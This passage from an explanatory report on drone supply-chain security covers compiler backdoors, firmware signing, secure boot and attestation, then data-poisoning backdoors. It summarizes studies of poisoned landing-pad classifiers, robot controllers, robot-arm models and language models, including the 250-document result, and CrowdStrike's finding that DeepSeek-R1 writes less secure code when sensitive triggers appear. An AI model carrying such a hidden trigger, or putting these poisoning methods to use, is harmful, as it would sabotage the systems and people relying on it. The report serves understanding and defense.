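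In the satellite study, 59 of the 126 projects had received no update for more than two years. Another attacker like Jia Tan might target such projects, because a tired maintainer of an abandoned library has good reason to welcome a capable volunteer.

### A clean source and a dirty compiler

A program called a compiler translates a drone's source code into the machine instructions that its processor runs, usually on a dedicated build machine. An attacker who controls the compiler or the build machine can put a backdoor in the firmware even if the source code contains none.

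*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) gives the classic demonstration of a backdoor that doesn't appear in the source code. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, first changed a compiler to recognise the source of the Unix login program and add a secret password to it. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second change, which made the compiler recognise its own source and insert both changes again. He compiled this version, installed the result and deleted the changes from the source. From then on, anyone who used the installed compiler to rebuild it from the clean source got a compiler that still contained the backdoor.

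Wheeler (2010) writes in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that Thompson used his tampered compiler against another group at Bell Labs, which never noticed. In 2023 Thompson sent the code to Cox, who ran it and published an annotated copy in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023). Skrimstad built a similar self-reproducing attack on the compiler for the Go programming language in a thesis that also covers real attacks through compilers, including XcodeGhost, a tampered copy of Apple's development tools that infected iPhone apps in 2015.

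Reproducible builds are the main check on build machines. The term means that two independent builds of the same source produce exactly the same file, down to the last bit, as *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025) defines it. The check works like this:

1. The developers remove anything that makes builds differ by accident, such as the time of day or the name of a folder.
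2. They publish the source and a record of the tools they used.
3. Somebody else builds the same source with the same tools on another machine.
4. Both sides compare their files. A difference means that something other than the source affected at least one of the builds.

The Reproducible Builds project (2026) promotes this method and wants several outsiders to use it independently, so they can agree on whether an attacker has compromised a build.

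In May 2026 Debian, one of the largest Linux distributions, announced in *bits from the release team* (2026) that its software would block new packages that nobody could reproduce, along with existing ones that had stopped being reproducible. Borisov, in *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing*, reported that more than 98% of builds for the coming release were already reproducible. Gevers (2026), in *Re: bits from the release team*, said some packages will get exemptions. The rule indirectly helps drones whose companion computers or ground stations run Debian or a system based on it, but it doesn't cover the flight firmware that a drone maker builds.

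ArduPilot's developers advise users to build the firmware themselves if they want to be sure they are flying the code they reviewed. Users who do this don't have to trust the project's build server, but they do have to trust their own compiler and computer.

Reproducible builds might not have exposed the xz backdoor. Two honest builders who started from the same compromised release archive, under the same conditions, could have produced identical compromised libraries, so comparing them would have shown no difference. The comparison also fails if both builders use the same compiler and it secretly inserts a backdoor, as in the attack Ken Thompson described.

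Wheeler's answer to the compiler problem is diverse double-compiling. Let *A* be the suspect compiler, *s* its published source, and *c(s, X)* the program that some compiler *X* produces from *s*. A natural first test is to rebuild the compiler with itself and see whether *c(s, A)* = *A*. A malicious compiler passes this test because it puts the backdoor back. Wheeler therefore brings in a second compiler *T* from a different origin:

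*B* = *c(s, T)*
*C* = *c(s, B)*

*B* will usually not match *A* bit for bit, because *T* generates machine code differently. But *B* should behave as the source *s* prescribes, so compiling *s* with *B* should produce a file, *C*, that is identical to *A*. If *A* contains Thompson's additions, *C* will lack them and the two files will differ.

*T* can contain backdoors, as long as none of them affects this particular compilation. To defeat the test, an attacker would have to compromise two unrelated compilers in compatible ways. The test cannot find a backdoor in the source of *A*, because it shows only that the compiler matches its source.

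### When the signature is genuine

Once the firmware is built, its maker can sign it. A signing program uses the firmware and a private key, which the maker keeps secret, to produce a short digital signature. Every drone carries the matching public key and uses it to check that the signature belongs to exactly that file. Changing a single bit of the firmware makes the check fail, and nobody can feasibly produce a new signature without the private key.

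Suppose that a drone maker releases an update to fix a faulty battery warning, and that an attacker has control of its build machine.

1. A programmer writes the fix. Colleagues review it and find nothing wrong, because nothing is wrong with it.
2. The build machine fetches the reviewed source. Malware on the machine adds a backdoor during compilation and leaves the source repository untouched.
3. The machine produces firmware *F′* when it should have produced *F*.
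4. The maker signs *F′* with its real private key.
5. The drone downloads *F′*, checks the signature, finds it valid and installs the backdoor.

In symbols, with private key *k* and public key *K*, the drone calculates

verify(*K*, *F′*, sign(*k*, *F′*)) = valid

The signature is valid because the attacker changed the file before the maker signed it. It shows that the file has not changed since signing, and no one has stolen a key or broken any cryptography.

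| Check | What it compares | Result in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | The change and its stated purpose | Passes, because the source is clean |
| SBOM | Listed components and known vulnerabilities | Passes, because no catalogue lists the backdoor |
| Signature | The delivered file and the signed file | Passes, because they are identical |
| Independent rebuild | The signed file and a new build of the source | Fails, because *F′* differs from *F* |

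Only rebuilding the code on a second machine exposes the attack, and only if that machine is free of the same malware. The rebuild also requires the source code. Anyone can try it with an open-source autopilot, but the owner of a drone with closed firmware depends on the manufacturer or an auditor given access by the manufacturer.

Attackers have done this on a large scale to SolarWinds, an American company whose software manages computer networks. In an attack discovered in 2020, they inserted a backdoor called SUNBURST during the build. The source repository was clean, and the company signed the finished update with its own certificate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that about 18,000 customers installed it. SolarWinds said that fewer than 18,000 may have done so, wording that *The State of SBOM Tools* (2025) repeats. The US government responded by requiring SBOMs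 from its software suppliers, although an SBOM would probably not have revealed this backdoor.

### Stolen keys and hijacked update servers

An attacker who controls only the update server is in a weaker position. In 2010 and 2011, intruders broke into the servers that distributed ProFTPD and vsFTPd, two file-transfer programs, and replaced the official releases with backdoored ones. In the backdoored vsFTPd, entering a smiley face as the user name opened a command shell. The false releases stayed up for days. Users would have caught the swap if they had checked a signature made with a key that was not on the server.

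If the malicious file on the Quantum Systems server had a valid signature, the intruders had probably also gained access to the signing key or an earlier stage of production.

An attacker who has the private key can sign any file, and every drone that trusts the key will accept it. Makers can reduce the risk by keeping the key in a hardware device that signs files without revealing it, and by requiring two people to approve each signature. But an intruder who has taken over the approval system might still get the device to sign a malicious file without copying the key.

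*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* recommends another safeguard, a public log of every signature. If the maker finds a signature in the log that it cannot account for, it knows that someone has used its key. The log does not stop the first malicious update. It helps only if drones reject files missing from the log and someone at the company reads it.

The open-source autopilot PX4 comes with an example signing key so that developers can try out the system, and PX4's *Bootloader Secure Boot* warns manufacturers to replace it. The private half of that key is in the public source code. If a manufacturer forgot to replace the key, anyone could sign firmware that would pass its drones' signature checks.

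ArduPilot's developers disclose in *Creating Tamperproof Firmware* that they keep a private key of their own so that a selected senior developer can rescue a partner's drone in an emergency. Because they disclose this, the key is not a backdoor. The service is sensible for a company that has lost its keys, but anyone who stole the rescue key could in principle sign firmware for drones from many companies. A manufacturer with demanding customers should probably ask whether it needs the service.

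A signature also remains mathematically valid after the maker finds a flaw in the software. Unless the drone blocks downgrades, an attacker can install a genuine old release and exploit the flaw.

### Reflashing a drone by hand

Someone with physical access to the drone, such as a repair technician, customs officer or previous owner, could try to bypass the update system and write new firmware directly to its memory. The usual defence is secure boot, which checks the firmware's signature every time the drone starts.

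In PX4's version, the manufacturer first installs a bootloader that contains its public key. When the autopilot starts, this bootloader runs before anything else and checks the firmware against the 64-byte signature stored next to it. If they match, the firmware starts; otherwise, the autopilot stays in the bootloader and waits for a valid version, so the drone can't fly. The ArduPilot option works on the same principle and normally lets a manufacturer install up to two public keys of its own.

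Secure boot is optional in both PX4 and ArduPilot. PX4's developers intend theirs for manufacturers and warn that losing the private key makes it impossible to sign further updates. ArduPilot's developers warn that a mistake during installation can leave the autopilot unusable. Hobbyists who follow the normal instructions don't get secure boot, and they have some reason not to want it, since it also stops owners from installing their own modified firmware.

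With secure boot, the autopilot's bootloader checks the autopilot's firmware but not the companion computer, which needs its own secure boot system. ArduPilot can also run small Lua scripts stored on a memory card. Someone who swaps the card could add a malicious script without changing the signed firmware, so the developers suggest building scripts into the firmware, where the signature covers them.

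The bootloader also needs protection. Manufacturers of PX4 drones install it through a debug port, a set of electrical contacts that gives direct access to the processor. PX4's developers tell manufacturers who lose their key to recover through the same port. Unless the manufacturer locks the port, an attacker with the right tool can replace the bootloader with one that trusts a different key.

Some cheap drones appear to have no such protection. In the two Holy Stone drones with usable firmware, More and colleagues found no encryption and no cryptographically signed startup stage. The debug port on the HS175D's flight-control chip was open, and they could read the chip's memory. They did not install altered firmware, so the study does not prove that either drone would run it, and the processor could have a check elsewhere. Still, an attacker would have good reason to try installing it. The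 study's sample was two inexpensive models from one brand, and more expensive drones can be much better protected.

DJI's Mavic Pro has signed and encrypted firmware as well as secure boot. In *Applying Fault Injection to the Firmware Update Process of a Drone* (2023), the security firm IOActive describes trying to get past these protections with electromagnetic pulses. The team corrupted the drone's memory in a controlled way during an update but had not yet run its own code. The result suggests that a well-equipped laboratory with physical possession of a drone may eventually defeat good software protection, but it provides little evidence about remote attacks.

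Secure boot happens inside the drone, so a distant operator has to trust that it worked. Remote attestation lets the drone prove to another computer which software it started. In a typical design:

1. Each program calculates a fingerprint of the next one before starting it, using a hash function such as SHA-256.
2. A protected chip adds each fingerprint to a running total: new total = hash(old total + fingerprint). Software can add to the total but cannot set it back to an earlier value without a restart.
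3. The operator's computer sends the drone a random number.
4. The chip signs the total and the random number with a key that never leaves it.
5. The operator's computer checks the signature and compares the total with the value for the approved software.

The random number prevents a compromised drone from replaying an old answer. An operator could require a correct answer before every flight and ground any drone that gave a wrong one. This would be a good way to find a reflashed drone in a large fleet.

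Attestation needs a protected chip, and someone has to keep a list of approved values for every version and configuration. It normally covers the software that the drone loaded at startup, so it can miss an attacker who breaks in afterwards. It would also accept the battery update with the compromised build, because the drone would correctly report that it was running *F′* and the manufacturer's list would include *F′* as the approved version.

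Civilian drones seem far from this sort of outside control. Rout and Kumar (2025) argue in *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* that ready-made drones lack the hardware and software support authorities would need to enforce flight restrictions on an aircraft whose owner or attacker ignores them.

### Code that an AI model writes

Programmers now get much of their code from AI models, which can't be interviewed as human contributors can. A model can introduce a weakness by accident. In principle, its developer or someone who has tampered with its training could also make it write insecure code under certain conditions.

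*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes how the security company CrowdStrike looked for something like this in DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and combined each with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as a financial institution in Taiwan or a government organisation in the USA. The descriptions had no bearing on the tasks. The researchers sent each combination to the model five times, for a total of 30,250 requests, and had another AI model grade the security of the answers.

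Without any such description, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases. When the code was described as being for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%, about 43% above the baseline. References to the Uyghurs and to Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

In one example, a request for a payment program for a financial institution in Tibet produced code with secret values written into it and an unsafe way of reading users' data. The same request without the mention of Tibet produced a secure program.

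The effect is probably real, but the 27.2% figure may overstate it. Each description had only 250 answers, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. With 121 descriptions to compare, a gap of that size could be partly luck. The rate moved in the same direction for several politically sensitive subjects, which is better evidence than the result for any one of them.

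DeepSeek-R1's insecure code is probably not the result of a backdoor. CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code on purpose. It favours the explanation that training the model to follow Chinese political rules gave it negative associations with politically sensitive subjects, which then affected unrelated work. The model would then have something like a trigger and a hidden behaviour, but without the intent that a backdoor requires. For a drone developer in Taiwan, the practical risk would be much the same. DeepSeek-R1 is also nearly two years old, and its successors may behave differently.

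A malicious coding model would resemble Thompson's compiler in that the programmer's request would contain no trace of the backdoor. The model's output is source code, though, so people can still review it before they compile it. But unlike a compiler, the model may answer the same request differently each time, so they cannot use a reproducible build to check it.

CrowdStrike recommends that, before adopting a model, developers test it in the setting where they will use it, since general benchmarks would miss a problem that appears only with certain customers or places. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* proposes collections of components that several people have reviewed and that have passed sandbox tests. Using them would limit how much new code needs checking, though the xz attack showed that reviewers also need to see the build scripts and test files.

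AI can also do some of the reviewing, since it can read every line of a large release, including the dull parts that a human would skim. In its test, CrowdStrike compared its AI grader with a human on 85 of the answers. The grader identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy, or about eight errors, which is useful for a first pass. But these were fairly short programs with ordinary flaws, so the result is weak evidence that AI would catch a backdoor that an expert has spread over several files of an autopilot.

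Other machine-learning methods analyze how people contribute to a project rather than the code itself. Kokkonis and colleagues mention one that searches a project's history for suspicious patterns. It might in principle have flagged something odd about Jia Tan, but they say it still raises many false alarms.

If an AI audit uses a publicly available model, an attacker can run that model on the backdoored code before submitting it and keep rewriting the code until the model finds nothing. A project can make this harder by using several models and keeping some of its tests private. It should also avoid having the same model write and approve the code, since a model that misses a weakness while writing may well miss it again while reviewing.

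## How is a backdoor trained into a drone's neural network?

An attacker can train a backdoor into a drone's neural network through data poisoning, which means adding training examples that pair a trigger with a wrong answer. The usual software checks would not reveal the backdoor, because the training program can still be clean, the build reproducible, and the signature on the finished model genuine.

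Laboratories have trained backdoors into image classifiers many times, and more recently into networks for a wheeled robot and robotic arms. The evidence on drones is weaker. In a 2025 experiment on landing pads, researchers tested a backdoored network on stored images but did not use it to land an aircraft.

### Teaching one network two tasks

Suppose a company wants a network that classifies camera images of a landing pad as clear or blocked. Its staff collect thousands of images and label each one correctly. During training, the network outputs a probability for each label, and a formula computes a loss, a number that is large when the network gave a low probability to the label recorded for that image. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, and it goes through the whole collection many times without checking whether the labels are correct.

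An attacker with access to the images could add a small mark, the trigger, to some pictures of blocked pads and label them "clear". The network can most easily reduce its loss on these pictures by associating the mark with the label "clear", while still learning to judge ordinary pads correctly. If the network steered a machine, the attacker would change the recorded movement instead of the label.

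With *N* honest examples and *M* altered ones, the poisoning rate is

α = *M* / (*N* + *M*)

and ordinary training looks for the weights that give the lowest value of

total loss = (1 − α) × (average loss on honest examples) + α × (average loss on altered examples)

The first term of the loss trains the network to do its intended task, and the second trains it to do the hidden one. An attacker who also runs the training can give the second term extra weight.

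An invented example shows why a small α can be enough. The attacker has altered 100 of 10,000 training images, so α is 1%. The loss on one image is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the listed label. The table compares a clean network with a backdoored one that is slightly worse at its normal task.

| | Honest network | Backdoored network |
|---|---|---|
| Typical *p* on honest images | 0.95 | 0.94 |
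| Typical *p* on altered images | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| Loss on honest images | 0.051 | 0.062 |
| Loss on altered images | 3.912 | 0.030 |
| Total loss | 0.99 × 0.051 + 0.01 × 3.912 = 0.090 | 0.99 × 0.062 + 0.01 × 0.030 = 0.062 |

Training favours the backdoored network because its total loss is lower. Only one image in a hundred is altered, but the network without the backdoor does so badly on those images that they account for more than 40% of its loss.

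Researchers usually judge the result by two measures, which *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) defines for classifiers. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that it puts in the attacker's chosen class. In the invented example, the company might test the backdoored network on 2,000 ordinary images and get 1,880 correct answers, a clean accuracy of 94%. A network without the backdoor would have scored 95%, but the company doesn't have one to compare it with. If the attacker then tries 500 pictures of blocked pads with the mark and the network classifies 470 of them as clear, the attack success rate is also 94%.

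Real classifiers show the same pattern. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports attack success rates between 96.7% and 100% on two standard sets of small images. On the harder set, clean accuracy fell by at most 3.3 percentage points, in a simple linear classifier with a poisoning rate of 20%. Random forests, which are collections of decision trees rather than neural networks, were just as easy to backdoor. Mislabeling some images without adding a trigger visibly damaged ordinary performance, so a company would be more likely to notice it.

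Models generally learn poisoned examples more easily than clean ones, according to *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026). This is probably because the poisoned examples follow a simpler rule. The mark looks much the same every time, whereas it is hard to tell a blocked landing pad from a clear one in all kinds of weather.

A trained trigger is less exact than one in ordinary code. A programmer can write a condition that is true on one date and false on every other, but a network has to learn the condition from examples, so it may fail to detect the trigger in poor light or respond to something that merely resembles it.

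### Who could alter the training?

A company that supplies or labels images, or a stranger who gets altered pictures into a public dataset, can change the training examples but not how the network is trained on them. A reviewer might notice a blocked pad labeled "clear". However, Gao and colleagues describe methods that keep every label consistent with what a person sees in the picture, and inspecting the images would be much less useful against those.

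A contractor who trains the model has far more freedom. Gao and colleagues consider this the easiest position for an attacker, with success rates usually close to 100%, because the contractor controls both the data and the training. The contractor can even train the model to get past known defences. The customer receives a file of weights and finds nothing wrong if it tests only accuracy on clean inputs.

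The publisher of a pretrained model can pass a backdoor to companies it has never dealt with. A small drone company rarely has enough images to train a large vision network from scratch, so it may download one trained on general photographs, keep most of the weights and retrain the last layers on its own pictures. A backdoor in the weights it keeps may survive. In *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey of more than 500 papers on robots and similar systems, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn that many models share the same few vision encoders, the parts that turn an image into numbers for the rest of the network. A weakness in one encoder can therefore spread to every system that uses it.

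The publisher is also limited by not knowing what the customer will use the model for. Gao and colleagues describe an early attack of this kind in which the trigger still lowered accuracy after the customer retrained the model for a new task, but could no longer produce an answer the attacker chose. A random wrong answer might still be dangerous for a drone close to the ground.

An attacker could also use less obvious routes, such as tampering with the machine-learning library, joining a project in which several organisations train one model together, or changing the weights in the computer's memory after deployment.

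Published success rates depend heavily on which of these attackers the researchers assumed. A data supplier may not be able to achieve the same rate as a contractor.

### How an adversarial patch differs

An adversarial patch is a picture that makes a network give a wrong answer even though nobody tampered with its training. The attacker studies the trained network, computes a pattern that exploits its existing weaknesses, and puts the pattern where the camera will see it.

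Gao and colleagues call a patch that works on many images a "ghost" backdoor, because it affects a clean model much as a trigger affects a backdoored one. But an attacker who plants a real backdoor can choose almost any trigger, while the design of a patch depends on the network under attack. Triggers also tend to succeed much more often than patches, especially when the attacker wants the network to give one particular wrong answer.

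Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues (2023), in *Flying Adversarial Patches*, applied the idea to drones. They attacked PULP-Frontnet, a public network that estimates a person's position so that a very small drone can follow them. The researchers computed a picture for a second drone to carry and worked out where it should appear in the victim's camera image. With the picture in view, the network reported a person at a location the researchers had chosen. The attack worked best with four or fewer such locations. The researchers expected that an attacker could gain full control of the victim's movements this way, but they had tested the method only on stored images.

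*Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023), a follow-up, reports real flights in which the victim followed the attacking drone, with an average error of 0.47 metres from the path the attacker wanted. The average error was 0.34 metres when a person was also in the flight space, partly because of the route the person happened to walk. These errors are large for a path that swung only half a metre to either side, since a drone hovering in the middle would never have been more than half a metre off. The flights are good evidence that a patch can distract a drone from its task, but weak evidence that an attacker can steer it precisely.

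Some authors also use the word "backdoor" for attacks that don't involve training. *SSD* (2025) describes an attack in which a drone's navigation system receives false satellite positions, with errors small enough to stay below the system's alarm threshold. The attack is spoofing if the false positions come from a transmitter on a nearby drone, and a backdoor in ordinary code if they come from malware planted in the aircraft. Inspecting the training data would not help against either version, or against adversarial patches.

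### The landing-pad experiment

Ahmari, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Study of Trojan Vulnerabilities in UAV Autonomous Landing*, tested data poisoning on a task that real drones perform. They filmed landing pads from a custom-built aircraft and extracted more than 5,000 images with varied lighting, obstacles and camera angles. They used 60% of the images for training, 20% to check progress during training and 20% for the final test.

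The trigger was a small chessboard pattern. The researchers tried three sizes and chose the smallest, five squares by five, because it caused errors and was still fairly hard to notice. They put it into 30% of the training images and gave those images wrong labels, so the network would learn to misjudge a pad with the pattern on it.

They used VGG16, an image classifier already trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. (The paper's abstract mentions DroNet, a network for steering drones, but they trained VGG16.) They replaced its final layers with new ones and trained only these for 120 passes through the data, then also adjusted the last four layers of the original network for another 120 passes. The finished model had about 15.2 million weights. It correctly classified 96.4% of the clean images but only 73.3% of the images with the trigger.

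The network worked well on ordinary pads and noticeably worse when the pattern was present, as expected from a backdoor. But the experiment provides little evidence of how much control an attacker would have.

Ahmari and colleagues used a very high poisoning rate of 30%. Their training set was 60% of 5,000 images, or 3,000, so they altered about 900. Somebody who can alter that large a share of the training images has almost complete control of the dataset. Other attacks work at far lower rates. *CIS-BA* (2025) describes a backdoor in an object detector whose success rate levelled off once the poisoning rate passed 0.9%. Ahmari and colleagues might also have succeeded with fewer images, but they report results only for 30%.

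Accuracy is also a poor measure of the attacker's control. Even with the pattern in view, the network gave the correct answer almost three times out of four. If the attacker wanted it to get every triggered test image wrong, the attack success rate was at most 26.7%, and the network would have made some of those errors without the trigger. Researchers routinely get success rates of 97% or more with simple classifiers.

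Ahmari and colleagues don't report a comparison with an unpoisoned network. Such a network might also misjudge some pads with a chessboard on them, because the pattern covers part of the picture and looks unlike anything in normal training data. So the fall of 23.1 percentage points could be partly an ordinary vision failure. Training the same network on clean data and testing it on the same triggered images would have shown whether it was.

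Finally, the network never controlled a drone in flight. A landing drone takes many images of the pad, and the pattern would grow from a speck to a large part of the view as the drone came down. The landing software might ignore a single wrong answer among many correct ones, or abandon the approach. The harm also depends on which mistake the network makes. In one of the paper's examples, the network classifies a safe landing zone as unsafe. A well-designed drone would presumably look for another place to land, which is a nuisance and could become dangerous if the battery were low. Classifying a blocked pad as clear would be much worse.

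In an earlier study cited by Ahmari and colleagues, Mynuddin and colleagues used their own datasets to reveal Trojan behaviour in drone navigation. *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) mentions a backdoor in the system that a group of drones uses to decide where to send its computing work. Such a backdoor would presumably affect flight only indirectly.

### A wheeled robot and a patch on the floor

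Unlike a classifier, which gives one answer for each image, a controller takes actions that change what the camera sees next. A backdoor meant to steer a machine therefore has to keep working through a whole series of actions. The landing-pad experiment didn't test this, but several groups have tested it with ground robots.

*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studied reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error from rewards. A small robot, the TurtleBot3, had to use a camera and a laser scanner to drive to a goal indoors without hitting obstacles. The trigger was a printed patch on the floor, and the hidden behaviour was to turn left, turn right, stop or drive straight towards an obstacle.

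The researchers trained the controllers in a simulator and tested them on the real robot. They poisoned 5% of the training steps, choosing those with the greatest influence on what the controller learned. Without the patch in view, the backdoored robot reached its goal in 89.1% of trials, compared with 91.1% for one without a backdoor. With the patch in view, it did what the attacker wanted in 83.5% of trials. Three older methods succeeded in 21% to 57% of trials on the same robot. When the researchers switched to another learning algorithm, their method succeeded in 76.3% of trials and the older ones in 12% to 47%.

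The older methods were developed mainly in simulations where the attacker could control everything the software observed. In the real world, a patch changes only the camera image. The laser readings keep varying as the robot moves, so the controller rarely receives the same combined input twice. Huang, Ye and colleagues reduced this problem by training with many variations of the patch. With a single fixed design, the attack's success rate fell to 43.4%. The problem could be greater for a drone, which combines camera images with readings of motion, height and position, particularly if the network itself takes in all those readings.

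A higher poisoning rate made the backdoor more reliable but also made the robot worse at its normal job:

| Share of training steps poisoned | Attack success rate | Reached the goal without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.5% | 89.1% |
| 10% | 88.7% | 87.3% |
| 15% | 89.4% | 81.6% |

At 15%, the robot failed almost one in five ordinary trips, which an owner might well notice. The researchers don't report the number of trials behind these percentages, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

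The method in this paper adds a training step that pushes the controller towards the attacker's chosen movement, even though the attacker can supposedly alter only a small part of the training data. A company that only supplied images could not add this step, so the 83.5% figure is better evidence about a dishonest contractor than about a dishonest image supplier.

The robot was also slow, with a top speed of 22 centimetres a second, so the patch could stay in view for a long time. A drone flying at 10 metres a second is about 45 times as fast.

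### Robotic arms that follow instructions

A newer type of controller, the vision-language-action model, is a neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. Developers train these models on demonstrations, recordings of a robot carrying out a task correctly. An attacker can poison the training data by adding recordings of a different task.

In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a common set of tests for attacks on these models and added their own backdoor, which makes the robot carry out a complete sequence of movements the attacker has chosen. They poisoned 4% of the demonstrations, using an object in view together with a word in the instruction as the trigger. In simulation, the robot performed the attacker's sequence in 58.4% of triggered trials on average, with model averages ranging from 75% for OpenVLA to 48% for π0-fast.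 The average was only 28% on the most varied set of tasks, which had few demonstrations to poison.

They then tested the attack on a real robot arm running π0-fast. The normal task was to put a blue cup on a plate. One backdoored version was meant to drop a piece of fried chicken in the rubbish bin instead, and another was meant to put the chicken on the plate. The attack succeeded 50% of the time on average across the two versions, and the arm completed 60% of its normal tasks when the trigger was absent.

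An older attack, TabVLA, makes the arm open its gripper and drop whatever it is holding. Its success rate fell much more between simulation and reality. With a visual trigger, it worked in 94% of simulated trials with π0-fast, but in only 20% of trials with the real arm. Most backdoor research on these models has relied on simulation, so this drop is a good reason for caution about success rates near 100%.

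*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported a much stronger result with a poisoning rate of 1%. They tested four models on four sets of simulated tasks, with 500 triggered attempts for each combination. The robot completed the attacker's task in 78.2% of attempts on average, compared with 15.5% for the best earlier method at the same poisoning rate. Success on ordinary tasks was 3.8 percentage points below the published results for unpoisoned models.

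The physical test used one model trained on four tasks, with 200 clean demonstrations and two poisoned ones for each. The trigger was an extra blue cup on the table, which the arm was meant to pick up and place on a white plate whatever its instructions. It did so in 46 of 80 trials, or 57.5%. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be from about 47% to 68%. When the cup was absent, the backdoored arm completed 48 of 80 ordinary tasks and an arm without the backdoor completed 50, so testing the arm on its normal work would have been unlikely to expose the backdoor.

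In the experiment, the attacker had full access to the model and could tune the trigger to it, then train it with a special procedure that kept honest and poisoned examples from interfering with each other. This is harder than slipping two bad recordings into a set of about 200, which a careless or dishonest supplier might easily do. In one simulated test, the attack's success rate fell from 86.4% to 20.4% with an untuned trigger, and to 68.8% with a tuned trigger but more ordinary training. A contractor could carry out the whole attack, and a data supplier could probably carry out part of it if the customer started from a public model, since the supplier could download the same one.

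The study also shows that disrupting a robot is much easier than steering it. In the physical trials, the trigger made the arm fail its assigned task 72 times out of 80, but the arm completed the attacker's task only 46 times. The gap was wider for one of the earlier methods, which in one simulated test made the arm fail 94.2% of its assigned tasks and achieved the attacker's goal in 35.6%. With these methods, the arm nearly always reached towards the right object but often failed to lift it or put it down properly.

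Counting failures alone can therefore overstate an attack's success. An OpenVLA model without a backdoor still failed about 32% of its tasks with the trigger object in the scene. If researchers count every failure as a success for the attacker, they include failures that a backdoor did not cause. The landing-pad experiment has the same weakness.

A saboteur may only want to disrupt a drone. A drone that misjudges its height for a second can crash, which is more harmful than a robot arm dropping a cup. Making the drone fly to a chosen place and land there would take sustained control, which even the best physical experiment achieved only a little more than half the time. The robot arms in these experiments were also bolted in place and moved familiar objects around a table. Wind, vibration and changing light could make a drone's backdoor less reliable, but they would also make ordinary failures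 more common, so the backdoor's effects would be harder to recognize as sabotage.

### Is 250 poisoned examples enough?

Poisoning 1% of a very large model's training data could mean planting millions of documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the data. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set.

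Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. A model with the backdoor would produce normal text until the phrase appeared, and then produce gibberish. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

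The researchers found much the same thing when they fine-tuned an existing model, or trained it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. This time the hidden behaviour was complying with harmful requests. The attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. In a separate test, continued training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor.

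The number 250 does not carry over to other cases. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 training runs on a language model that operates software tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a working backdoor, even when they made up 49% of the data, and working backdoors became common only from about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but when there was at least as much clean data as poisoned data, most of the backdoored models did not show the planted behavior until the trigger appeared.

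Given these results, a drone developer may not be able to dilute a few bad recordings by adding thousands of extra flights. But the results do not show that 250 images could backdoor a flight model. Producing gibberish is a very simple behaviour, and Anthropic, in its account of the work, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviours. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that companies use to make a language model safe and helpful.

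The robot experiments don't show whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the training data matters more, either. When Li, Zhao and colleagues raised the poisoning rate for OpenVLA from 2% to 4%, average attack success rose from 61% to 75%, and going to 10% added almost nothing. But they raised the rate by poisoning more of the same demonstrations, so the number of poisoned examples rose along with their share. To separate the two effects, someone would have to keep the poisoned demonstrations fixed and add more clean ones, ideally with a model that flies a drone.

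The examples are also hard to compare because some contain much more data than others. The poisoned documents for a language model averaged about 1,680 tokens, the short pieces of text that such models process. A landing-pad classifier learns from single pictures, while a robotic arm learns from recordings that each contain many images and movements. At 20 movements a second, a ten-second recording contains 200 movements, so even two poisoned recordings can give the model a fair amount to learn from.

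Anthropic points out that an attacker's main difficulty is getting material into the training data, more than producing enough of it. Anyone can publish a web page that a language model might later learn from. Drone footage more often comes from the company's own flights or from a few suppliers, which keeps strangers out. But a supplier that provides thousands of images could easily include several hundred altered ones.

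## What could set off a backdoor in flight, and what could it make the drone do?

A radio message, a date, a place, an object in view, a word in an instruction or the aircraft's own movement could set off a backdoor in flight. The drone might then crash, drift off course, miss an obstacle, leak data or take orders from someone else. Researchers have demonstrated several of these triggers in trained models, mostly in simulation, but they used robots with arms, wheels or legs rather than drones.

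Ordinary test flights are a poor way to find a trigger. If it turns up by chance in a share *p* of flights, the probability of meeting it at least once in *n* flights is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a trigger occurs in one flight in 100, there is a 95% chance that it will occur at least once in 300 test flights. If it occurs in one flight in 10,000, the chance falls to 3%. Even when the trigger does occur, the testers still have to notice that something has gone wrong. An attacker wants a trigger that is rare during testing but certain to occur, or easy to arrange, at the chosen moment.

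| Trigger | What the attacker must control | Chance of an accident | Would ordinary testing meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
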